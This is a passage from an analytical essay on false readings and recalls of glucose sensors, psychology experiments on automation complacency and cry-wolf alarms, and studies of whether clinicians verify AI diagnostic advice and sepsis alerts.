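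Abbott had by then received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that were "potentially associated" with the fault. Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States. By 7 January 2026 the worldwide count had reached 860 serious injuries and was still seven deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category, on 4 February.

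A false low harms people when they act on it. Suppose a sensor reads 100 mg/dL too low and the wearer's glucose is a harmless 140. The screen shows 40 and the alarm sounds, so she takes 15 grams of sugar. If that raises her glucose by 30, the screen now shows 70, which still counts as low, so she follows the 15-15 rule and takes another 15 grams. Her glucose is now 200, but the screen shows a reassuring 100. At dinner she takes less insulin than usual, or none, because she thinks she has been low all afternoon.

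Her glucose may then climb past 300 while the screen shows a number over 200. A high alarm set at 250 won't sound until her glucose reaches 350. If she keeps taking too little insulin, her body starts to burn fat for fuel and releases acids called ketones, and she may end up in hospital with ketoacidosis. Treating one false low does little harm, as estimated earlier, but the harm is much greater when the same sensor, designed to last 14 days, keeps producing false lows and she responds to each one with more sugar or less insulin.

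Libre 3 sensors can send readings to connected insulin pumps. A pump that cuts insulin when the sensor reads low would also do so on a false low reading, without any action by the wearer.

Newsroom America (2026) describes a similar problem with certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which were recalled because they can falsely detect a blockage, sound an alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user responds. Unlike a false glucose alarm, this one harms people who ignore it or sleep through it, because they go without insulin. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

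### What the injury reports can show

The 860 injuries and seven deaths were reported as associated with the fault, but some of these people may have fallen ill for another reason while wearing a sensor from the affected line. Other injuries surely went unreported. Most of the rise from 736 to 860 came after the public announcement, so it may partly reflect older cases that people reported once they heard of the problem.

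If Americans had worn 1.5 million of the affected sensors, the 57 American reports would be very roughly one for every 26,000 sensors. But some of those sensors had expired unused, and only some of the rest gave false readings, so the risk from a sensor that was actually faulty must have been higher.

The published counts also don't show which of the injured did a fingerstick and which didn't. Some were probably hurt because they skipped the check. Others may have done it too late, or seen the two devices disagree and believed the wrong one.

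At least some users did notice. Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, a page for customers, says the company learned of the fault through product monitoring, after users reported incorrect low readings. A meter is the most obvious way to discover such an error, though someone who felt well through a night of alarms might also have become suspicious.

### Why the trial and the recall are compatible

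REPLACE-BG included some bad sensors. If each sensor lasted a week, the sensor-alone group wore about 3,900, and a fault affecting one sensor in 200 would have appeared about 19 times. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that people can cope with ordinary, scattered faults under a narrow testing rule, but it couldn't include a manufacturing fault that arose years later in another company's product.

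Even if such a fault had occurred during the trial, the main result would hardly have changed. If one person in 1,000 wore a sensor so misleading that they spent two of the 26 weeks entirely outside the 70–180 range, the group's average time in range would fall by about 0.005 percentage points, against a noninferiority limit of 7.5. Among a million users, the same fault would affect 1,000 people, some of whom might be seriously hurt, so even an accurate average is a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

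The other difference is calibration. In REPLACE-BG, it would probably have revealed within a day that a sensor was reading 100 too low. *Fuzzy Fault Detection and Band-Conditioned Data Quality Assessment for Sensor Streams* notes that the Libre 3 comes calibrated from the factory. A wearer who follows the instructions may therefore never learn that the sensor is wrong if nothing seems amiss.

The old rule of confirming every low reading would have suited this fault well. A sensor that reads far too low sets off many alarms, and a fingerstick after any one of them could reveal the problem, so the wearer wouldn't have to follow the rule very often. If she tested after about one alarm in five, at random, there would be an 89% chance that she had tested at least once by the tenth alarm. A compression low is different because it is temporary, so a skipped test is a lost chance to catch the error.

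This has two limits. The 22% of sensor users in the Ascensia survey who never did a fingerstick would gain nothing from more alarms, however many they got. And for those who do check, one surprising result may not be enough. A wearer who sees 60 on the sensor and 150 on the meter may blame the sensor's lag or the way she slept, and still trust the next reading.

COACH doesn't show that dropping the fingerstick is better overall either. Its participants had about 50 fewer debilitating lows per 1,000 people in six months, but wearers could keep the alarms that probably produced much of that benefit and still do occasional fingersticks. Dropping the rule prevents lows only to the extent that compulsory fingersticks would put people off wearing a sensor or delay their treatment. That may well happen, but none of these studies measured it.

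### Whether the current advice would catch a false low

Abbott and the FDA tell Libre 3 users to test with a meter when readings don't match their "symptoms or expectations". ANSHIN's participants had almost the same instruction. The rule is sensible when a sensor suddenly shows 45 in someone who has just eaten a large meal and feels fine, but it is much less dependable when a sensor reads moderately low for days.

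Symptoms are a poor guide here, because a man who sees a reading of 62 and feels well may assume he just isn't feeling the low. High glucose can cause thirst, tiredness and frequent urination, but these may come on slowly and are easy to blame on a hot day or a bad night's sleep. By the time he feels ill enough to doubt the sensor, the harm may be well under way.

Expectations should work better, at least for an experienced user. Someone who has eaten sugar twice and skipped a dose of insulin should be surprised to see another low. But people form their expectations partly from the sensor. After three days of low readings, a wearer may conclude that she has become more sensitive to insulin, and a doctor looking at the same trace may agree and reduce the dose. The next low reading then matches what both expect. A newcomer who has never managed diabetes with a meter has even less to compare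 the readings with.

REPLACE-BG's rule about lows that don't begin to rise within 20 minutes is more precise, since it specifies when the wearer should be suspicious. It would expose a sensor stuck at 50, but it could miss one that always reads 100 too low, because that sensor's reading still rises after the wearer has sugar.

A better safeguard against a lasting fault is to do fingersticks on a schedule, whatever the screen shows, as the T1D Exchange commenter did each morning. One per 14-day sensor, done after the less accurate first day, is about 26 a year, while confirming every alarm would take several hundred. A single test would miss a fault that developed later in the sensor's life, which is an argument for doing two.

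Whether even this is worth the trouble depends on how common such faults are. Let *q* be the share of sensors with a lasting fault, *H* the average harm that one test would prevent in a wearer with such a sensor, and *k* the cost of the test. The test is worth doing when

*qH* > *k*.

If one sensor in 1,000 is faulty, the harm prevented has to be worth more than 1,000 fingersticks. Preventing a death or a stay in intensive care easily meets that standard, but sparing someone a few unnecessary snacks doesn't, and *H* averages both. I expect the test to be worthwhile for people who depend entirely on insulin and can develop ketoacidosis quickly, but this is less clear for someone with type 2 diabetes whose body still makes plenty of insulin. Krakauer and colleagues report no ketoacidosis during a year of flash monitoring in REPLACE, although the participants had almost stopped doing fingersticks.

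### Alarms that make no sound

A phone can create the opposite problem, in which the sensor correctly detects a low but the wearer misses the alert. On 5 February 2025, FDA (2025) warned that users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated insulin systems had missed alerts from their smartphones. FDA added in the accompanying press release that these users thought they had set the alerts up. The agency linked missed alerts to possible cases of severe low glucose, ketoacidosis and death, but gave no figures.

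Alerts can be missed for ordinary reasons. A wearer may turn on "do not disturb" for a meeting and forget to turn it off, or refuse the app permission to send notifications. Wireless earphones and car audio can change an alert's volume or block it. The phone may put an app classified as unused into "deep sleep", and an operating system update may be incompatible with the app or change its settings.

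A rule for responding to alarms can't help here. The FDA recommends checking the phone's alert settings at least once a month, and again after any update or new accessory. It also advises users to turn off automatic system updates until they know that the app works with the new version, although this also delays security fixes.

If a setting changes at a random moment between monthly checks, it will stay wrong for about two weeks on average before the next check. Someone who normally gets one or two low alarms a day would probably notice the silence sooner, but someone who gets one a month would not, because they expect silence when all is well. Fewer false alarms make a monitor more pleasant to live with, but they also give the wearer fewer chances to notice that the phone has stopped sounding alarms.

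Drivers in Britain have some protection against missed alarms because they must look at their glucose every two hours, whether or not an alarm has sounded. This helps in a car, where they may not hear an alarm if the phone has just connected to the audio system. People who are asleep have no such safeguard unless they set a clock to wake them up to look. Sharing the readings with a parent or partner can help, since "do not disturb" left on by mistake on one phone won't silence the other.

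## Why people stop checking: experiments on automation

Someone whose glucose sensor has been right for months has little reason to keep testing it, and may then fail to notice when it goes wrong. Psychologists have studied the same pattern for decades in people who supervise automated equipment, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In these experiments, the researchers decide which warnings are true and a computer records every check, whereas in the glucose studies we have to guess from a daily average how many alarms people confirmed.

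### Reliability, workload and attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. Researchers had usually studied the two problems separately.

Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A student steering a simulated aircraft with a joystick sees it drift as soon as they stop, but neglecting a gauge that a computer is monitoring has no effect until the computer fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, cite several studies in which highly and consistently reliable machines were especially likely to produce complacency.

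Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions don't solve it. Each time people check and find nothing wrong, the check seems unnecessary, and practice on a reliable machine consists mostly of such checks. Telling people to verify adds a task without giving them more time to do it.

Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect, continuous vigilance is impossible. Attention lapses regardless of expertise or motivation, even in elite soldiers and experienced meditators, so Sharpe wants designers to work around these limits instead of relying on training or willpower. The argument applies best to someone who must watch a screen for a rare event. A glucose alarm interrupts the wearer and requires only a brief effort, so lapses of attention explain a skipped fingerstick less well than they explain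 a failure to notice low glucose when no alarm sounds.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to the word "complacency". People can look at only one thing at a time, so even an operator who follows the best possible schedule of checks will sometimes miss a failure. Before calling operators complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked and show that they checked less often.

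Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a missed failure causes 20 minutes of extra work. Checking saves time only if more than one check in 120 finds a failure. If the machine fails once in every 1,000 checks, a sensible operator never checks, and so misses every failure. An experiment that counted only missed failures would make this operator look complacent. The previous section used the same reasoning to decide whether scheduled fingersticks were worthwhile.

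*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, since a machine that never fails needs no watching, and the result presumably depends on the costs the modellers chose. People who had worked with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the model's best pattern. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

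### Accepting an automated diagnosis

Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. When something broke, a computer aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Before ordering the repair, the students could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading disappeared after 10 seconds, and the students also had two small side tasks. They had already spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults without the aid.

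For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis, then counted how many of them each student opened. Students opened an average of 60% of these readings over the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly. The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair.

About four-fifths of the students who made this mistake had not opened all the relevant readings. The rest had opened them all and still followed the aid, so they either didn't take in the evidence or didn't believe it. During the first nine faults, students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

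This only partly answers Moray. The list shows what a complete check of one diagnosis involves, but not how often a complete check was worth the time. After a long run of correct diagnoses, a student with other work to do might reasonably have opened only half the readings.

The experiment also tested whether seeing failures in training helps. All the students heard that the aid could fail, and half of them also saw it miss two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, the aid missed the tenth fault. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. The first group learned almost as much from that one failure as the second group had from training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time.

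But students who had experienced misses in training paid more attention only while the aid was silent. They checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students and were just as likely to order the wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully but paid no extra attention when the aid was silent.

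If glucose users learn in the same way, a woman who has been woken by several false lows will check the next alarm with a fingerstick but will not become more suspicious of a normal reading at bedtime. To teach new users to question both alarms and normal readings, a clinic would have to show them both kinds of error, perhaps with one trace of a compression low and another of a steep fall that the sensor reported late. Seeing a trace may not work as well as experiencing the error, since the students who learned had experienced the failures themselves.

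*Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka in which the evidence was already on the screen, whereas the readings in Bahner's simulation took some effort to open. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

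On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map.

These students underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still not check it when checking would help. Wearers' opinions of their sensors may therefore be a poor guide to whether they test them.

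Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors that came from trusting it but caused a larger number of other errors.

### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms can also lead people to stop responding altogether, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called the "cry-wolf" effect in the 1980s. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises two experiments from 1995 that measured it. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. In the other, Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched how often they responded to the share of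 alarms that were true, so they ignored more alarms as that share fell. Only about 10% responded to every alarm when 75% were true or to none when 25% were.

This habit, called *probability matching*, feels fair but gives poor results if there is no way to tell which alarms are true. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70 times, while someone who responds to 30 at random is right about 58 times on average, because most of the responses go to false alarms and most of the true alarms get no response.

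Manzey and colleagues studied these choices in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers went past a control station, and a red light meant the contents were probably faulty. The students could send a container for rework or let it through. Meanwhile, they earned points by doing arithmetic to order supplies. A right decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5.

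The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, which moved the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. A glucose sensor's alarms for low glucose are likewise less often true for a wearer who seldom has lows than in a clinic study that induces them.

In the first experiment, the students couldn't check an alarm. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, they responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to only some, and three responded to practically all. Ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one carried the same penalty, so the best strategy for earning points was to ignore alarms that were usually false. The cry-wolf effect here was therefore not a lapse of attention.

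### What people do when they can check

In the second experiment, the students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and the fourth kept the short check but added another demanding task. The table gives the main response to alarms in three of the experiments.

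| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | Eight-second check | Eight-second check and an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly ignored | Mostly checked | Mostly ignored |
| 30% | Mostly ignored | Mostly checked | Mostly checked |
| 50% | About half acted on | Mostly checked | Mostly checked |
| 70% | Nearly all acted on | Mostly checked | Mostly acted on unchecked |
| 90% | Nearly all acted on | More often acted on unchecked | Mostly acted on unchecked |

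The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alarms. They checked most alarms even when nine out of ten were false, and none of them ignored more than 90%. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most when the odds were even and to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. As a result of this checking, 98% of the students' decisions about alarms were correct with the worst alarm, compared with 87% with the best one. Anyone who obeyed the best alarm every time would have been right 90% of the time, so the students must have ignored some true alarms.

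Manzey and colleagues call checking very unreliable alarms "over-checking" and regard it as a possible waste of effort. But Moray's objection applies to that word too, and the points suggest that little effort was wasted.

When 10% of alarms are true, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm, and about four of those 42 are faulty. A student who ignores every alarm gets those four wrong and loses two points on each instead of gaining two, a difference of four points per container. Perfect checking therefore adds about 17 points. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per 100 containers than those in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. The gain from perfect checking would nearly make up for that loss.

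When 30% of alarms are true, about 14 of the flagged containers are faulty and checking saves 56 points, well above the loss. The comparison is rough, because the 14 lost orders are an average over three conditions, come from separate groups of students, and partly reflect time spent checking containers with a green light. Still, it suggests that the students were behaving more sensibly than the term "over-checking" implies.

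The students didn't treat the two kinds of error equally, however. Most accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container when 90% of alarms were true, but wouldn't accept the same risk of letting a faulty one through when 10% were true, even though both errors lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story made misses seem more serious, or that people find it easier to forgive themselves for obeying a warning than for ignoring it.

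Lengthening the check from eight to 14 seconds reduced checking only a little, but adding a task changed behaviour much more. With the least reliable alarm, three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, and the cry-wolf effect returned even though they could still check. Checking remained the main response when 30% or 50% of alarms were true, so the busy students mostly saved time when they could already judge fairly well whether an alarm was true.

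### How false alarms and misses affect people differently

The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance, which is how readily people act on an alarm, and reliance, which is how far they trust its silence. He argued that compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when it is silent.

Manzey and colleagues' results largely fit this. Students who got many false alarms still rarely checked green lights that were almost always right. When they had a way to check, they were very sensitive to misses. The share of green lights they checked rose from almost none to about 40% as the share that were correct fell from 98% to 93%. With the extra task, it rose only to about 9%, so busy people stopped checking sooner when the alarm was silent than when it sounded.

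Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a less clear-cut pattern. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one of two aids that were right on 60% of trials. One of the imperfect aids sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and 40 of those alarms (56%) were true, almost the same share as for the CareSens Air at 70 mg/dL. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge left its safe range.

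Students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. Students whose aid gave false alarms accepted 35% of them and were worse overall at telling failures from normal readings. The false-alarm group also steered badly before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. With only seven or eight people in each group, the gap between 243 and 182 may be due to chance, but the false-alarm group was clearly worse than the group with a perfect aid. False alarms had made students watch the gauge even when the aid was silent, so their reliance on its silence fell as well as their compliance with its alarms. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

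The two experiments may have had different results because people verified alarms differently. Manzey's students could open an image that gave a definite answer, while Dixon's had to interpret a difficult gauge, which is easier for someone who has already been following it. If this explains the difference, false alarms will draw attention away from other work mainly when the evidence is hard to read at short notice. A fingerstick is more like Manzey's image, but a wearer who is tired of false lows and keeps glancing at the sensor's trace is behaving more like Dixon's students.

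### Whether a second person helps

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether having a second person watch would reduce skipped checks. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

Two people checking independently should catch many more failures than one. If each notices 80% of failures, together they should miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and notices only 55%, together they catch about 80%, which is no better than one person alone. Psychologists call this relaxation *social loafing*. It could explain the result, although both crew members may instead have looked and believed the machine.

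Training helped more than adding a second person did. After Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes, the participants followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as before. So Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias is too sweeping if it means that training has no effect. The pattern makes sense because a wrong instruction reminds people of what they learned, while an unannounced event doesn't.

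Parents and partners of people who wear glucose monitors are often like a second crew member. Sharing readings protects the wearer less if each person assumes the other will get up. It should work better if a couple agree who will respond on a given night and the other acts only if the alarm keeps sounding.

Making people answer for their decisions had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that telling some of them they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the result doesn't establish that a sense of responsibility causes checking. It does suggest that telling people they are responsible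 is a weak way to get them to check.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that weren't there, apparently because they had filled in what they expected to see. If trained pilots can do this shortly after a flight, wearers who say in a survey that they always confirm their readings may sincerely remember checks they didn't make.

### Which results apply to glucose users

The result most likely to carry over to glucose monitors is that people adjust their response to an alarm according to how often it has been right. This fits the families affected by hyperinsulinism, who had reason to doubt their sensors and reported testing a lot. It also means two people with the same sensor may reasonably treat it differently if one has low glucose much more often.

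The effect of workload should also carry over to glucose alarms. Argento's barista, with a queue of customers and a drink in one hand, is in much the same position as the students who had an extra task. Behavior at night is harder to predict from the experiments, because all the students were awake and well. A wearer at 3 a.m. has no competing work, but may be half asleep or confused by the low glucose itself.

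There is less reason to expect wearers to check as often as Manzey's students did. The students' check was painless, always right and a few clicks away, and they kept it up for less than half an hour. The small difference between eight and 14 seconds doesn't show how often people will check when they have to get out of bed and prick a finger several hundred times a year. The young people in the CITY trial are better evidence, and nearly all of them stopped confirming their readings.

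The students' willingness to ignore alarms also shouldn't carry over directly, because the stakes differ. Under the plant's scoring, a student who can't check does better to ignore an alarm that is less than 50% likely to be true. In the earlier glucose example, where ignoring a real low is assumed to be ten times as bad as treating a false one, eating sugar is the better choice whenever the chance of a real low is above about 9%. A wearer who stops doing fingersticks can therefore still respond sensibly by treating every alarm instead of ignoring it.

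Wearers also bear the consequences themselves, which should give them something like the inner sense of accountability that Mosier's more careful pilots reported. But a check can leave a wearer with a sore finger or lost sleep, while an operator who makes a pointless check on an employer's time loses little. Self-interest should therefore make wearers more selective about when to check, and could easily reduce the total number of checks.

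Feedback is the hardest thing to compare between these experiments and glucose monitoring. The students in Manzey's experiment practised with a buzzer that sounded after every mistake, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the alarm was right. Wearers get a new reading every few minutes, but it comes from the same sensor they would need to check. A wearer who eats sugar at every alarm without testing first will seldom find out which alarms were false. If he sleeps through a low that the sensor missed and wakes with normal glucose, he may never know it happened.

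## Whether clinicians verify AI warnings and advice

A fingerstick is cheap and quick, usually gives a clear answer, and doesn't rely on the sensor it is checking. Clinicians who want to verify an AI system's output rarely have a test with all four properties. A radiologist often has only the image that the software has already analysed. A nurse who gets an alert about a deteriorating patient can go to the bedside and notice things the software has no data on, but the visit takes time and may not show whether the alert was right.

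It is also hard to find out whether clinicians verify alerts. Hospitals can count how often staff respond to an alert, but a click on "acknowledge" doesn't show whether anyone examined the patient.

### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the course covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

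Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations containing errors. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the sound ones, it was right about 62% of the time on the three cases with errors. The doctors therefore resisted many of the errors but missed nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

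The doctors had about twelve minutes per case, enough to look something up. But their accuracy scores don't show whether a doctor who accepted the AI's answer consulted nothing or checked a textbook and still preferred it. Since every doctor took the training, we also can't tell how much it helped. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which correct advice helped 223 health professionals a great deal, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

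Some experiments deliberately prevent clinicians from checking AI advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing AI advice, and the researchers barred them from consulting textbooks, guidelines or websites between the two rounds. That restriction is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of the AI, but it means the study can't show whether doctors would check the advice against those sources.

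*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

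These radiologists had the evidence on the screen and could have looked again in a few seconds, but they would have been judging the same image after reading the suggestion. They had no separate measurement that could prove the suggestion wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a more recent breast-imaging simulation, also found that further training made residents less susceptible, but it included only 20 residents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

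### Checking the sources an AI cites

An AI system can make its answers easier to check by showing its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links the passages it finds to its answer, and tested it on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

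Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported CORA.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
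| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA's sources were useful evidence of whether its answers were right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one supportive, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors who had the correct answer usually gave it up.

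The weakness of this check is that CORA chose the sources. Even though a textbook is independent of the AI, a search that starts from the wrong idea can find a genuine passage that seems to fit it. A doctor who searched for the evidence personally would have a more independent check, but it would take several more minutes per question.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the causation could also be reversed. A doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may read its sources generously. The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions.

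CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a doctor who accepted every answer without reading any sources would have scored about five points higher than these doctors did. They rejected correct advice 61 times when they were wrong, and rejected incorrect advice only 31 times when they were right.

That is a reason to doubt that human review always adds accuracy, but it doesn't justify dropping the review. The study weighted every question equally, whereas in a clinic, missing a melanoma is much worse than prescribing an unnecessary cream for eczema. A doctor who catches only the dangerous errors could do a lot of good while lowering the average score.

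### How often sepsis alerts are right

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill within hours or days, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records for early signs and alerts the staff.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model from Epic, an electronic health records company, on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At the time of the study, 731 hospitals used this version, which gives every patient a risk score every 15 minutes. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system.

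The workload looks worse when you count individual scores instead of patients. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

A true rate of 13% is close to that of the CareSens Air's alarms at 54 mg/dL, and in the earlier worked example checking was the best response to an alarm that unreliable. Whether it is best for sepsis depends on different costs. If 20% of alerts are true, checking first beats treating at once when

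0.8*F* > *k* + 0.2*D*,

where *F*, *k* and *D* are again the costs of unneeded treatment, of the check and of delay. For sepsis, *k* and *D* can both be large. A proper check takes skilled staff time, and Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, cite an increase in mortality of about 8% for each hour's delay in treatment. Doctors often compromise by taking blood, starting antibiotics, and stopping them if the tests point to something else.

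### What confirming a sepsis alert involves

No bedside test can confirm or rule out sepsis. A clinician has to examine the patient, read the chart and usually order blood tests. These include lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and a culture to look for bacteria. The culture commonly takes a day or more.

One clinician may have many of these checks to make. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study of how to use such alerts when staff are scarce, describes a physician assistant who covers about 200 patients in a shift. If 20 of them set off an alert and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks alone take five hours. The study's model counts a patient as served if the physician assistant arrives within eight hours of the alert, which is far longer than it takes to find a glucose meter on the bedside table.

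### Whether staff respond

Two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis model, in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses closed only about 5.9% of its alerts without giving a response. In about 55% of cases, the nurse chose the option to notify a doctor immediately. Other options included saying that the nurse suspected no infection or that treatment was already under way.

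The nurses had few alerts to check. Each got an average of 1.65 a month, whereas a person with a glucose sensor may get that many in a day. COMPOSER also labels a case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert when the patient is too unlike those in its training data. Boussina and colleagues say this had cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work. Nurses passed most alerts on to a doctor, so the department checked them in two stages, with the less demanding check first. But the figures don't show how many nurses went to look at the patient before they clicked.

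The Johns Hopkins hospitals used another model, TREWS, which asked clinicians to record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. At five hospitals between 2018 and 2020, clinicians recorded an answer for 89% of the patients it flagged, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they assessed. They confirmed it in 71% of those whose records later met the criteria for sepsis, so they rejected 29% of the true alerts. Some of those patients may not yet have shown clear signs when the clinician looked.

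The alert at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital, which used fixed rules instead of machine learning, was much less popular. It popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult patient who met its criteria. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed the hospital's trainee doctors in 2022, and 62 of the 80 who knew the alert called it unhelpful. Of 67 trainees who disliked the hospital's sepsis tools, 50 objected that the tools flagged patients who weren't septic, and 46 that the patient was often already being treated. Only 13.7% of the trainees replied to the survey, and those who were annoyed may have been more likely to reply.

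The second complaint affects how to interpret counts of dismissed alerts. A doctor who closes an alert about a patient already on antibiotics hasn't skipped a check, because the alert was correct but redundant. A high dismissal rate may therefore reflect well-informed doctors, and the only way to tell is to look at what happened to the patients.

### Whether the bedside check is independent

A clinician at the bedside has evidence that the software lacks, such as the sight of a patient with a worrying chart sitting up and eating lunch. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, reports that nurses and doctors regard their intuition and what they see when they are with the patient as their advantage over alert systems.

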